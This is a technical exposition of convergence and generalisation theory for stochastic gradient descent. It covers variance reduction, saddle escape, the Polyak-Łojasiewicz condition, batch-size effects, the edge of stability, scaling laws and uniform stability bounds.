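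Variance reduction corrects the delay. Cutkosky and Orabona (2019), in *Momentum-Based Variance Reduction in Non-Convex SGD*, add one term to the average in their algorithm, STORM:

d_t = (1 − a)d_{t−1} + a∇f(w_t; z_t) + (1 − a)[∇f(w_t; z_t) − ∇f(w_{t−1}; z_t)].

The term in square brackets estimates how much the true gradient changed during the last step. Both of its gradients use the same example, so most of the noise cancels. For this to work, the gradients on a typical example must change gradually, which is the condition of mean-squared smoothness:

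E‖∇f(u; z) − ∇f(v; z)‖² ≤ β²‖u − v‖².

Mean-squared smoothness holds with the same β if the loss on every example is smooth with constant β. STORM's correction then has an average squared error of at most β²η²‖d‖² per step. These errors are zero on average and uncorrelated from step to step, so over 1/a steps they add up to a squared error of about β²η²‖d‖²/a. With ordinary momentum, the squared delay error is β²η²‖d‖²/a², which is 1/a times as large. STORM can therefore take steps of size √a/β = ε/(βσ), and needs about Δβσ/ε³ steps. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the step size is 100 times as large as for SGD, but each step needs two gradients.

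An earlier algorithm, *SPIDER* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2018), computes an accurate gradient from a large batch, updates it by adding estimated changes, and periodically starts again with a new large batch. On a training set of n examples, it needs on the order of √n/ε² gradients if that is less than 1/ε³. For n = 50,000 and ε = 0.001, this is about 224 million, compared with 50 billion for gradient descent.

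Arjevani and colleagues prove that 1/ε³ is the best possible rate under mean-squared smoothness. Their original chain violates this condition because the noise jumps abruptly from one coordinate to the next. They smooth out the jump, but the noisy slope is still 1/p times its true size whenever it appears, so the stochastic gradient changes faster than the true gradient by a factor of order 1/√p, or σ/ε. The loss must therefore be smoother by the same factor, and replacing β by βε/σ in Δβσ²/ε⁴ gives Δβσ/ε³. They leave open whether an algorithm that computes only one gradient per example can reach this rate.

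Variance reduction has had less success in training neural networks than its convergence rate suggests. Cutkosky and Orabona suspect that earlier versions did poorly because they used huge batches and needed step sizes and batch sizes that balanced several unknown constants exactly. Their method, STORM, needs no large batches and sets its step size from the lengths of past gradients.

### A Hessian that changes gradually

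Momentum can also reduce its delay without a second gradient. If the algorithm computes each gradient at a point slightly ahead of its current position, it can make the average of those points match where it is now. Where the slope changes at a constant rate, the errors from points behind and ahead cancel. The remaining error depends on how fast the curvature changes.

A loss has a Lipschitz Hessian with constant ρ if moving a distance r changes its curvature in any direction by at most ρr. The delay error for steps of length r is then of order ρ(r/a)² instead of βr/a. With a = ε²/σ² again, steps can be about a√(ε/ρ) long while keeping this error below ε. Each step lowers the loss by about ε times its length, so the run takes about Δσ²√ρ/ε³·⁵ steps. *RanSOM* (2026) credits this rate to a 2020 paper by Cutkosky and Mehta, whose method also normalises the step length.

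*Second-Order Information in Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2020) proves that 1/ε³·⁵ is optimal for methods that compute one stochastic gradient per example and use no other information. If the method can also multiply a stochastic Hessian by a vector, which often takes about as much computation as a gradient, the rate improves to 1/ε³. This product estimates how much the gradient changes along a step, so it can replace STORM's second gradient.

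Smoothness of third and higher derivatives does not improve the exponent further, even if the method can query those derivatives. This is true only of noisy problems. With exact information, each further derivative lowers the exponent, from 2 towards 1.

### Escaping saddle points

An ε-stationary point may still be a saddle. A second-order stationary point must also have no direction in which the loss curves clearly downwards. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a point where the gradient has length at most ε and the curvature is at least −√(ρε) in every direction. For ρ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, this still allows downward curvature of up to 0.01.

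The network with two weights and loss (ab − 1)² shows how an algorithm can leave a saddle. Gradient descent that starts at a = b = 0 never moves, because the gradient there is zero. But the curvature is −2 in the direction where a and b increase equally. With a step size of 0.05, a small displacement in that direction grows by 10 per cent per step, from 0.000001 to 0.1 in 121 steps. The only other stationary points are global minima, so escaping the saddle is enough to solve the problem.

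Jin and colleagues therefore add a small random vector to every step. In a network with a million parameters, the component of a random vector along one particular direction is typically a thousand times smaller than the whole vector. Because the growth is exponential, starting from this smaller component adds only about 73 steps in the example above. They prove that if the loss on every example is smooth, SGD with these perturbations reaches a second-order stationary point in about 1/ε⁴ steps, and this number grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters. Without that assumption, their bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which makes it far too large for modern networks.

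Even an exact second-order stationary point is not always a local minimum. For example, w³ has zero slope and zero curvature at w = 0, but it is lower at every negative w. For some problems, such as filling in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix, researchers have shown that every local minimum is global, but no such result covers deep networks in general.

### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

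The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition leads all the way to the global minimum. It requires a constant μ > 0 such that

‖∇F_S(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(F_S(w) − F*)

at every w, where F* is the lowest possible training loss. A point with zero gradient must then have zero excess loss. Convexity is not necessary: w² + 3 sin² w curves downwards in places but satisfies the condition, and its slope is zero only at w = 0. The sigmoid plateau violates the condition, and so does the saddle of the two-weight network.

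The proof of Ghadimi and Lan's theorem showed that one SGD step lowers the expected loss by at least (η/2)‖∇F_S‖² − βη²σ²/2. The PL condition turns the first term into at least ημ times the excess loss. If e_t is the expected excess loss after t steps, then

e_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ημ)e_t + βη²σ²/2.

Without noise, the step size can be 1/β, and each step removes a fraction μ/β of the excess loss. For μ/β = 0.1, the excess falls below 1 per cent of its initial value after 44 steps. Optimisation researchers call this linear convergence, although the decay is exponential.

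With noise, the excess loss falls exponentially to a floor of βησ²/(2μ). A step size of η = μδ/(βσ²) puts this floor at δ/2, and the excess loss then reaches δ in (βσ²/(μ²δ)) ln(2Δ/δ) steps. For Δ = β = σ = 1, μ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 53,000. The squared gradient norm is at most 2β times the excess loss, so reaching an ε-stationary point takes on the order of 1/ε² steps, up to the logarithm. The PL condition also helps bound the generalisation gap of long training runs.

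### Weaker assumptions

Several papers from 2026 study how much of this still holds when the standard assumptions fail. When the variance grows with the squared distance from the starting point, the best rate is Upadhyay and colleagues' 1/ε⁶. *Lower Bounds and Proximally Anchored SGD for Non-Convex Minimization Under Unbounded Variance* (Fazla, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) explains where the exponent comes from. Its proof places the chain at the end of a long, gentle slope. A loss that can fall by Δ can have a slope of steepness ε and length Δ/ε, so the variance at the far end is of order B²Δ²/ε², where B is how fast the noise grows with distance. Substituting this for σ² in Δβσ²/ε⁴ gives B²βΔ³/ε⁶. Under mean-squared smoothness the rate improves to 1/ε⁴.

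Their own method reaches both rates by pulling the parameters back towards an anchor point that it moves occasionally. SGD's slowdown depends on how far the parameters move. If they stay within a fixed distance of the start, the variance is bounded and SGD's usual 1/ε⁴ rate applies.

Smoothness can also fail. In language-model training, the curvature tends to be larger where the gradient is larger. A loss is (L₀, L₁)-smooth if

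‖∇F(u) − ∇F(v)‖ ≤ (L₀ + L₁‖∇F(u)‖)‖u − v‖

for all u and v at most 1/L₁ apart. With L₁ = 0 this is ordinary smoothness with β = L₀. The function e^w satisfies the condition with L₀ = 0 and L₁ = 2, but no finite β works for it.

Liang and Luo (2026), in *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Stochastic (L₀, L₁)-Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, prove that the best possible number of gradients is of order

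(L₀Δ/ε² + L₁Δ/ε)(1 + σ²/ε²).

The construction for the lower bound was found with the help of the AI models ChatGPT-5.5 Sol and ChatGPT-6 Astra. SGD achieves the rate if it averages over large enough batches and divides each gradient by its length, which keeps the steps short where the loss is steep. With L₀ = L₁ = Δ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the L₁ term adds only 1 per cent, so the weaker assumption barely slows convergence at high accuracy.

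However, (L₀, L₁)-smoothness must hold for the average loss. Suppose two examples have the losses h(w) + cv and h(w) − cv, where v is an additional parameter. A large c makes both gradients long, so each loss can satisfy the condition even if h is very sharply curved. The cv terms cancel in the average, leaving only h. Liang and Luo use this kind of example to show that (L₀, L₁)-smoothness of the individual losses gives no finite bound on the number of steps that holds in every dimension.

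Liang and Luo's result also covers heavy-tailed noise, for which only the α-th moment is finite, with α between 1 and 2, if (σ/ε)^{α/(α−1)} replaces σ²/ε². Ou and Wang (2026), in *Tight Heavy-Tailed Complexity Bounds for Optimizing Polyak–Łojasiewicz Objectives*, do the same for the PL condition. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible number of gradients for an excess loss of δ is

(β/μ) ln(Δ/δ) + (β/μ)(σ²/(μδ))^{α/(2(α−1))}.

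The first term remains even without noise, and the second is what noise adds. With β = σ = 1, μ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 10,000 for α = 2 and about 316,000 for α = 1.5. The method limits how far each gradient can deviate from an estimated centre, so rare, huge gradients have little effect. The lower bound requires the number of parameters to grow with the accuracy. With a single parameter, the factor β/μ disappears from both terms.

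If the loss has kinks, theorists look for a Goldstein stationary point, near which some average of gradients is small. According to *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026), gradient noise does not worsen the best possible rate for finding such points, although it does worsen the rate for smooth losses.

Whether SGD is optimal also depends on how the gradient is measured. *When and Why SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (Tao, Yu and Zhang, 2026) measures it by the sum of its components' absolute values instead of its length, and bounds the noise separately for each parameter. SignSGD moves every parameter by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. By this measure, if the noise affects only a few parameters, SignSGD can need fewer gradients than SGD by a factor of up to the number of parameters, though its rate is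 still 1/ε⁴. In the paper's experiments, SignSGD converged faster than SGD when pretraining the language models nanoGPT and LLaMA.

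## What do these rates say about how long a real network takes to train?

The bound of 8Δβσ²/ε⁴ steps cannot predict how long a real network takes to train, because Δ, β and σ² are unknown and the network's loss is probably not the worst that fits the assumptions. The bound's dependence on batch size is more useful, because most of the unknown constants cancel when we compare two runs that differ only in batch size.

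### Larger batches save steps up to a point

With batches of B examples, the bound on the average squared gradient becomes

2Δ/(ηT) + βησ²/B,

where η is still at most 1/β. Setting both terms to ε²/2, as before, gives a step size of η = ε²B/(2βσ²) and a run of T = 8Δβσ²/(Bε⁴) steps. Doubling the batch then doubles the step size and halves the number of steps, and the run processes the same number of examples in total.

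This works until the step size reaches its maximum of 1/β, at a batch size of 2σ²/ε². The noise σ²/B is then ε²/2, and a larger batch can only reduce this remaining noise. The number of steps therefore levels off at 2Δβ/ε², the figure for gradient descent. For Δ = β = σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound gives the following numbers.

| Batch size | Step size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|
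| 1 | 0.005 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| 200 | 1 | 400 | 80,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 222 | about 222,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | about 202 | about 2 million |

If every processor handles one example per step, 200 processors finish this run 200 times as fast as one, but 10,000 finish it only about 400 times as fast. The critical batch size, at which returns diminish, grows as 1/ε². In theory, larger batches therefore become useful later in training, when the gradient has shrunk relative to its noise.

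*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) measured this ratio directly. Their gradient noise scale is the variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient, which is σ²/ε² with ε set to the current gradient's length instead of the target. In their model, the number of steps at batch size B is proportional to 1 + B_crit/B, so a run at the critical batch size B_crit takes twice the minimum number of steps. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch across image classification, language modelling and game playing. It ranged from tens of thousands for ImageNet images to millions for agents playing the video game Dota 2, and it rose during training as the loss fell.

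Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, counted the steps that networks needed to reach a fixed error on held-out data, and retuned the step size for each batch size. As in the table, increasing the batch size first reduced the number of steps proportionally, then by less, and eventually not at all. The batch size at which returns began to diminish varied enormously between tasks, and momentum raised it. The theory therefore predicts the shape of the curve, but engineers still have to measure where diminishing returns begin for their own network.

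The stability of SGD on a quadratic loss offers another explanation of the bend. According to *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026), SGD is stable roughly when η and η/B are each below a limit. With small batches, η/B reaches its limit first, so the largest stable step size grows in proportion to B. With large batches, η reaches its limit first, and that limit is the same as for gradient descent.

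*Momentum in large-batch training* (2026) derives an exact condition for a quadratic loss with label noise. It implies that the step size η must stay below both 2B divided by the sum of the curvatures in all directions, where B is the batch size, and about 2 divided by the largest curvature. If the curvatures add up to 1,000 and the largest is 10, the first limit is 0.02 for a batch of 10 and 0.2 for a batch of 100. The second limit is about 0.2 for any large batch, so the largest usable step size stops growing at a batch of around 100. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) also finds that smaller batches can only lower the largest stable step size, and that moderate batches already come close to full-batch gradient descent's limit.

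### The gradient does not always shrink

The convergence theorems measure progress by the length of the gradient. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, measured this length while training four networks, each with SGD with momentum and separately with AdamW. For the two image classifiers, both ResNet-18s, they computed the gradient over the whole training set after every epoch. For the language models BERT and GPT-2, whose training text was too large for this, they used 100,000 examples every 10,000 steps.

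| Network | Training data | Length of run | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, small images in ten classes | 200 epochs | Falls with both optimisers |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | Step size cut tenfold every 30 epochs | Rises |
| BERT, 110 million parameters | C4, text from the web | 1 million steps | Falls with AdamW |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | The Pile, a mixed text collection | 1 million steps | Hardly falls |

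Even so, the loss kept falling on ImageNet and the Pile. Tran and colleagues conclude that ε-stationarity may be the wrong measure of convergence for deep networks.

The measurements do not contradict the theorem, which gives an upper bound on the average squared gradient norm over a run of plain SGD. If Δ = 10, σ² = 1 and β = 1,000, the theorem guarantees only that the root-mean-square gradient norm after a million steps is at most about 0.53, so a gradient norm that grows from 0.1 to 0.4 would satisfy it. Many of the smoothness estimates in these experiments were between 1,000 and a million, and with β = 1,000,000 the guarantee weakens to about 4.6. Engineers cannot use a bound this loose to determine when a network has finished training.

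Some networks have no useful stationary point. Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, consider networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. Multiplying certain weights by a positive constant leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient of the prediction loss has no component along those weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, pulls them towards zero. Nothing balances this pull, so the total gradient can be zero only if those weights are zero. Gradients far from zero may therefore be normal at the end of training. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, trained an image classifier four times from different starting points. The weights followed very different paths, but the test accuracy settled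 into the same distribution.

Neurons that never learn can also keep the loss above its minimum. In *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025) study fully connected networks with activation functions that are flat over some interval, such as max{0, x}. Random initialisation can put a neuron on the flat part for every input. Its gradient is then zero, so it never learns. They prove that SGD and Adam have a positive probability of never approaching the lowest possible population loss, and that this probability tends to one as networks of limited width become deeper. The result does not quantify how much these neurons raise the loss, which in a wide network may be very little.

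Tran and colleagues also tested the steps of the convergence proofs. For convex losses, the proofs bound the excess loss by the inner product of the gradient with the displacement from the minimum. Using the end point of an earlier run as the minimum, they summed both quantities over training and divided the total inner product by the total excess loss. A ratio of at least 1 fits the proofs, and a ratio of K between 0 and 1 weakens their bounds by a factor of 1/K. The ratio stayed above 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.1 for BERT, but it was negative for GPT-2 and ImageNet, the same two tasks on which the theory failed by the other measure.

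For smooth nonconvex losses, the proofs rely on each step reducing the loss. Tran and colleagues took the inner product of each step with the gradient at the point where it landed, computed from a fresh batch. A negative value means that the loss is still falling in the direction of the step. The average was positive in almost every deep-learning experiment, so the typical step went past the point where the loss stopped falling. The only exception was GPT-2 on the Pile, where the average also became positive when they shuffled the data.

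On a parabola with curvature λ, a step overshoots the minimum if ηλ exceeds 1 but raises the loss only if ηλ exceeds 2. Determining which happens in a real network requires measuring the curvature.

### The edge of stability

The sharpness of a loss is its largest curvature in any direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. On the parabola λw²/2, each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. If λ is below 2/η, w converges to zero, but above 2/η the factor is less than −1, so w changes sign at every step and grows without limit. The same threshold appears in the one-step proof, where the factor 1 − βη/2 is positive only if β < 2/η.

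Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured sharpness while training networks by gradient descent on the full training set at every step. They trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of η = 0.01. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η = 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, as on the parabola, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. Training did not diverge, however. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss went up and down from step to step while falling over longer periods. Many other networks, including a language model, behaved the same way. The effect was weaker for wide or shallow networks and for easy tasks.

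Avoiding this regime takes many more steps. When Cohen and colleagues trained a larger image classifier, VGG, with steps small enough to approximate a continuous path, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A step size that stays below the threshold throughout must be less than 2/2,227.6 ≈ 0.0009, and training to 99 per cent accuracy then takes at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a step size of 0.16. A convergence theorem that requires a stable step size therefore overestimates this network's training time by a factor of at least 50, even before accounting for the theorem's worst-case constants.

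These experiments also cast doubt on the assumption that β is a fixed property of the network. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness rose from 200 towards 300. Tran and colleagues saw their estimate of smoothness rise whenever the schedule lowered the step size. If an engineer measures β and then sets η = 1/β, β will grow. Cohen and colleagues found that training was slower when they reset the step size to 1/λ at every step than when they kept it at the inverse of the initial sharpness.

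### Why training does not diverge

One explanation is that the walls of the valley become less steep further out. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022) proves that if the loss grows more slowly than a quadratic around a minimum, gradient descent with too large a step oscillates instead of diverging, at a level that depends on the step size. Ahn and colleagues show that gradient descent with η = 2/39 diverges on the loss 20a² + b², whose sharpness is 40, but remains bounded on tanh(20a² + b²), which has the same shape near the minimum and flattens out further away. Activation functions can have this effect in a network. In their CIFAR-10 experiment with a step size of 2/30, a network without activation functions diverged, while the versions with tanh or max{0, x} trained successfully.

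Ahn and colleagues also measured how much each step reduces the loss. They divided the change in the loss by η‖∇F_S‖², the decrease that the slope alone would produce. In the one-step proof this ratio stays below zero. With small steps it was close to −1, but at the edge of stability it fluctuated around zero. When they trained a network by SGD with batches of 32, the expected change was not negative at most of their measurements, although the loss fell over the run. The edge of stability is a problem for variance reduction, which relies on similar gradients at neighbouring points, because the gradients at successive points there are nearly opposite.

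The flattening of the walls does not explain why the sharpness stays so close to 2/η. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, build on an earlier finding that the oscillation itself lowers the sharpness. Suppose the weights are displaced by x from the middle of the valley along the sharpest direction u. To second order in x, the gradient there is

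∇F_S + xλu + (x²/2)∇λ.

The second term makes the weights bounce back and forth. The third term is a multiple of the gradient of the sharpness, so a step against it moves the weights to where the valley is wider. For example, the loss ba²/2 has curvature b along a, and each step lowers b by ηa²/2. With η = 0.01, this is 0.005 when a = 1 and 0.5 when a = 10. If b is slightly above 2/η = 200, the oscillations in a grow until they push b below 200, and then they shrink. In a network, ordinary training then raises the sharpness again and the cycle repeats.

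The central flow is a smooth path that averages over these oscillations. It follows the gradient while the sharpness is below 2/η. At that value, the flow removes the part of the gradient step that would raise the sharpness further. The loss along this path always falls, and the observed loss is the loss along the path plus the contribution of the oscillations. In an experiment with an image classifier that reached the edge of stability after about 2,900 steps, the flow stayed close to the actual weights, while a continuous path that ignored the oscillations drifted away.

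Central flows may also explain why the gradient norm can be a poor measure of progress. At a sharpness of 200, a displacement of 0.01 adds only 0.01 to the loss but 2 to the gradient norm. A large gradient may therefore come mostly from oscillating across the valley. The theory reproduces the smoothed loss curve, but it does not forecast training time, because following the flow requires the network's gradients and curvatures along the whole path. It covers only training in which every step uses the full dataset, and why sharpness tends to rise remains unexplained.

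Mulayoff and Stich (2026), in *On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD*, derive an exact condition for gradient descent to settle into a stable oscillation near a minimum. Their simplest examples are w²/2 + w⁴/4 and w²/2 − w⁴/4, which both have a sharpness of 1 at w = 0. When the step size η exceeds 2, gradient descent diverges on the first function, whose curvature increases away from the minimum. On the second, it alternates between two points, which are about ±0.22 for η = 2.1. Lowering η below 2 lets it converge to zero. With many parameters, the condition compares the fourth derivative in the sharpest direction with how fast the curvature in that direction changes as the weights move. An earlier conjectured condition counted only movement along the sharpest direction, so it is sufficient but not necessary.

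SGD can be unstable at step sizes where a quadratic approximation of the loss predicts stability. Suppose one example has the loss w²/2 + w⁴/4 and another has w²/4. A quadratic approximation that averages over both examples predicts stability up to a step size of 2.4, but Mulayoff and Stich prove that the expected distance from the minimum grows without limit for any step size above 2. The chance of drawing the first example many times in a row shrinks exponentially with the number of draws, but the distance those draws can produce grows faster than exponentially, so these rare sequences dominate the expected distance. Conversely, if every batch is stable on its own, SGD that starts close enough to the minimum converges in expectation.

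A typical run can stay bounded even when the expectation diverges. If each step either doubles w or sets it to zero with equal probability, the mean of w² doubles at every step, yet w almost surely ends at zero. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) finds that batch noise makes the variance diverge at a sharpness below 2/η, while typical runs can remain bounded at a sharpness somewhat above 2/η.

### Language models and the critical batch size

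Cai, Huang and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in language models with 43 to 787 million parameters, trained with AdamW (*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, 2026). At each of over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, added a penalty to cancel any downward curvature, and simulated further training with different step sizes. A run is at the edge of stability if the simulation stays bounded at the actual step size but diverges at a slightly larger one.

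Most runs were at the edge for much of training, and left it when the step size became small enough, for example after a large cut near the end. Runs with small batches did not reach the edge after the early phase. The batch size at which the edge appeared was larger for datasets with a larger critical batch size, which Cai and colleagues define as the largest batch whose final loss is within 0.3 per cent of the best. This correlation, which rests on only five datasets, fits the two limits in the batch-size calculation, where noise restricts the step size for small batches and curvature restricts it for large ones. A peak step size of 0.04, about ten times the estimated stable value, gave a higher final loss.

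### Predicting the loss curve

None of these results gives the loss after a chosen number of steps. Theories that predict it replace the worst-case loss with a specific model of the data. The simplest is linear regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features. The population loss is quadratic, with curvature λ_k along the k-th direction. Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the error in this direction by 1 − ηλ_k at every step. After T steps, the error is close to zero in directions whose curvature is well above 1/(ηT) and almost unchanged in those whose curvature is well below it.

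Suppose that the curvatures follow a power law, λ_k = k^{−a} with a > 1, and that the initial errors are equal in all directions. The first unlearned direction is then roughly k = (ηT)^{1/a}. Adding up the loss of all later directions gives an excess loss proportional to

T^{−(a−1)/a}.

With a = 1.34, the exponent is about 0.25, and doubling the number of steps lowers the excess loss by 16 per cent. The loss falls slowly because each doubling reaches only a few more directions, each of which matters less than the one before.

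Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, prove a version of this for SGD that uses each of n examples once, so that T = n for single-example batches. Their model has M parameters, which multiply random combinations of the original features. The excess population loss is of order

M^{−(a−1)} + n^{−(a−1)/a}.

The first term comes from directions that a model of this size cannot represent, and the second from directions that training has not yet reached. Gradient noise contributes less.

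Measured curves have a similar form. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues fitted the loss of language models as a constant plus two power laws, one in the number of parameters with exponent 0.34 and one in the number of training tokens with exponent 0.28. Setting a = 1.34 in the linear model matches the first exponent and predicts 0.25 for the second. But Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the same data in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024) and obtained about 0.35 and 0.37. No value of a can produce this pair, because under the assumptions of Lin and colleagues the exponent for data must be smaller than the one for parameters.

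Unlike a linear model, a neural network also learns its features during training. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, analyse a solvable model in which this nearly doubles the exponent for training time on hard tasks and leaves it unchanged on easier ones. The exponent therefore depends on the network and the task as well as on the spectrum of the data, and engineers estimate it from smaller runs. Small errors in the estimate greatly change the predicted training time. Halving the part of the loss that depends on training data takes about 12 times as many tokens with an exponent of 0.28, and about 6.5 times as many with 0.37. At a fixed batch size, the number of steps grows by the same factor.

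## Why should fewer training steps mean a smaller generalisation gap?

The generalisation gap can widen as training continues, because every further step lets some training example influence the weights. Convergence rates do not bound this gap, but stability theory does. If no single example can change the trained network much, the network cannot have adapted much to the quirks of its training set. After a few small steps, SGD has used each example only a few times, and each use has moved the weights by at most η_tG.

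Classical learning theory bounds the gap by the richness of the set of functions a model can represent. These bounds help little when a network has more parameters than training examples. In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) instead study how the algorithm searches that set. One of their examples, the k-nearest-neighbours rule, labels an input by a vote among the k closest training examples. The set of classifiers it can produce is infinitely rich by the standard measure. But removing one training example affects only the inputs that have it among their k nearest, so the rule is stable in an average sense.

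### Uniform stability

Suppose an algorithm A trains on a dataset S of n examples and returns the weights A(S). It has uniform stability ε if

E[f(A(S); z)] − E[f(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε

for every example z and every two datasets S and S′ that differ in a single example. The expectation averages over the algorithm's own random choices, such as the order of the examples. It does not average over the datasets or over z, so ε must cover the worst case.

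The definition above is from Hardt and colleagues, who needed one that covers SGD's randomness. Bousquet and Elisseeff's original definition is for deterministic algorithms and measures the effect of removing an example instead of replacing it. Replacing an example is the same as removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most twice as much.

For example, an algorithm might predict the average of n training numbers between 0 and 1, with the loss |w − z|. Replacing one number moves the average by at most 1/n, so the uniform stability is at most 1/n. The memorising program from the first section is at the other extreme. Its loss on an example can rise from 0 to 1 when that example leaves the training set, so its uniform stability can be as bad as 1.

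Misclassification error is either 0 or 1 on each example, so the uniform stability of a classifier trained without randomness is also either 0 or 1. It is 0 only if the training data never affect the classifier's predictions. The theory therefore uses losses that vary continuously with the weights.

### Why stability bounds the gap

The proof swaps one training example for a fresh one. Draw a training set S and a fresh example z′ from the same distribution, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the training set in which z′ replaces z_i. Since z′ is not in S, the expected population loss is

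E[F(A(S))] = E[f(A(S); z′)].

The expected training loss is the average over i of E[f(A(S); z_i)], where the algorithm has trained on the example that tests it. But z_i and z′ come from the same distribution, so exchanging their roles leaves the expectation unchanged:

E[f(A(S); z_i)] = E[f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′)].

Subtracting gives the expected generalisation gap:

E[F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S))] = (1/n) Σ_i E[f(A(S); z′) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′)].

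Each term on the right compares two training sets that differ in one example, using the same test example z′. Uniform stability bounds each term by ε, so the expected gap is at most ε. The same argument with S and S⁽ⁱ⁾ exchanged gives a lower bound of −ε.

The identity is exact, and the proof loses precision only when it replaces the average over datasets with the worst case. An algorithm that is very unstable in the worst case can therefore still have a small gap.

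This theorem bounds the gap on average over training sets. Bousquet and Elisseeff also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

2ε + (4nε + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where M is the largest possible loss and ε is the stability when one example is removed. For n = 50,000, M = 1 and 95 per cent confidence, this is about 0.027 if ε = 1/n. If ε = 0.01 it is about 11, which is vacuous, although the expected gap is at most 0.02. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) points out that a bound of this form gives nothing useful once ε reaches 1/√n, which is 0.0045 here. The results for SGD below concern the expected gap.

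### Two runs with the same random choices

Bousquet and Elisseeff applied their theory to algorithms that exactly minimise a training loss plus a complexity penalty. SGD on a neural network rarely reaches an exact minimum, so Hardt and colleagues analyse the training run step by step.

They compare two runs of SGD, one on S and one on S′, that start from the same weights and pick the same dataset positions in the same order. The runs can be paired this way because uniform stability depends only on each run's expected loss, which the pairing does not change. Let δ_t be the distance between the two weight vectors after t steps. If every example's loss is Lipschitz with constant G, the two networks' losses after T steps differ by at most Gδ_T on any example, so the uniform stability is at most G·E[δ_T].

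At each step, with probability 1 − 1/n, SGD picks a position where the datasets agree, and both runs take a gradient step on the same loss. With probability 1/n, it picks the position where the datasets differ. Each run then moves by at most η_tG, perhaps in opposite directions, which adds at most 2η_tG to the distance between them. The final distance depends on how the shared steps change the differences these rare steps create.

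### Convex losses

On a convex loss, a shared step with η_t ≤ 2/β never moves the two runs further apart. In one dimension, the slope of a convex function increases from left to right, by at most β times the distance. The step therefore moves the right-hand run left relative to the other, by at most η_tβ times the distance between them. If η_tβ ≤ 2, the runs may swap sides, but they end up no further apart than before.

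In several dimensions, let u and v be the two weight vectors and d the difference between their gradients. Convexity and smoothness together imply that the inner product of d with u − v is at least ‖d‖²/β, so

‖(u − v) − ηd‖² ≤ ‖u − v‖² − η(2/β − η)‖d‖².

The last term only reduces the distance if η ≤ 2/β. The distance can therefore grow only when SGD picks the differing example:

E[δ_{t+1}] ≤ E[δ_t] + 2Gη_t/n.

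Adding this up over the run and multiplying by G gives the first theorem of Hardt and colleagues. For convex losses, SGD has uniform stability of at most

(2G²/n) Σ_t η_t.

With a constant step size η, K epochs of single-example steps give a bound of 2G²ηK on the expected gap. If G = 1 and η = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 after ten epochs and 0.4 after twenty. Because n cancels out, a larger training set improves this bound only if SGD makes fewer passes over it or takes smaller steps.

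*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) splits the theorem's bound into a separate bound for each example. Replacing example i changes the loss by at most 2G² times the sum of the step sizes SGD used on that example. Each step uses exactly one example, so averaging these bounds over all n examples gives the theorem's formula. Returning the average of all the iterates instead of the last one halves the bound, because an example used late in training affects only a few of them.

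The convex bound cannot be improved under its assumptions. Suppose there is a single weight w, and all examples but one have zero loss. The remaining example has the loss −Gw in S and +Gw in S′. Each time SGD samples it, the two runs move apart by exactly 2Gη_t, and all other steps leave w unchanged. The expected loss on this example therefore differs between the runs by exactly (2G²/n)Ση_t. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, prove a lower bound of the same order with a less trivial loss, which curves upwards in most directions but is flat along the direction in which the datasets differ.

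However, a large uniform stability does not imply a large gap. *Convex SGD* (2024) cites this lower bound and still looks for a bound on the gap for convex losses that stays finite as T grows, though that bound may depend on the number of parameters.

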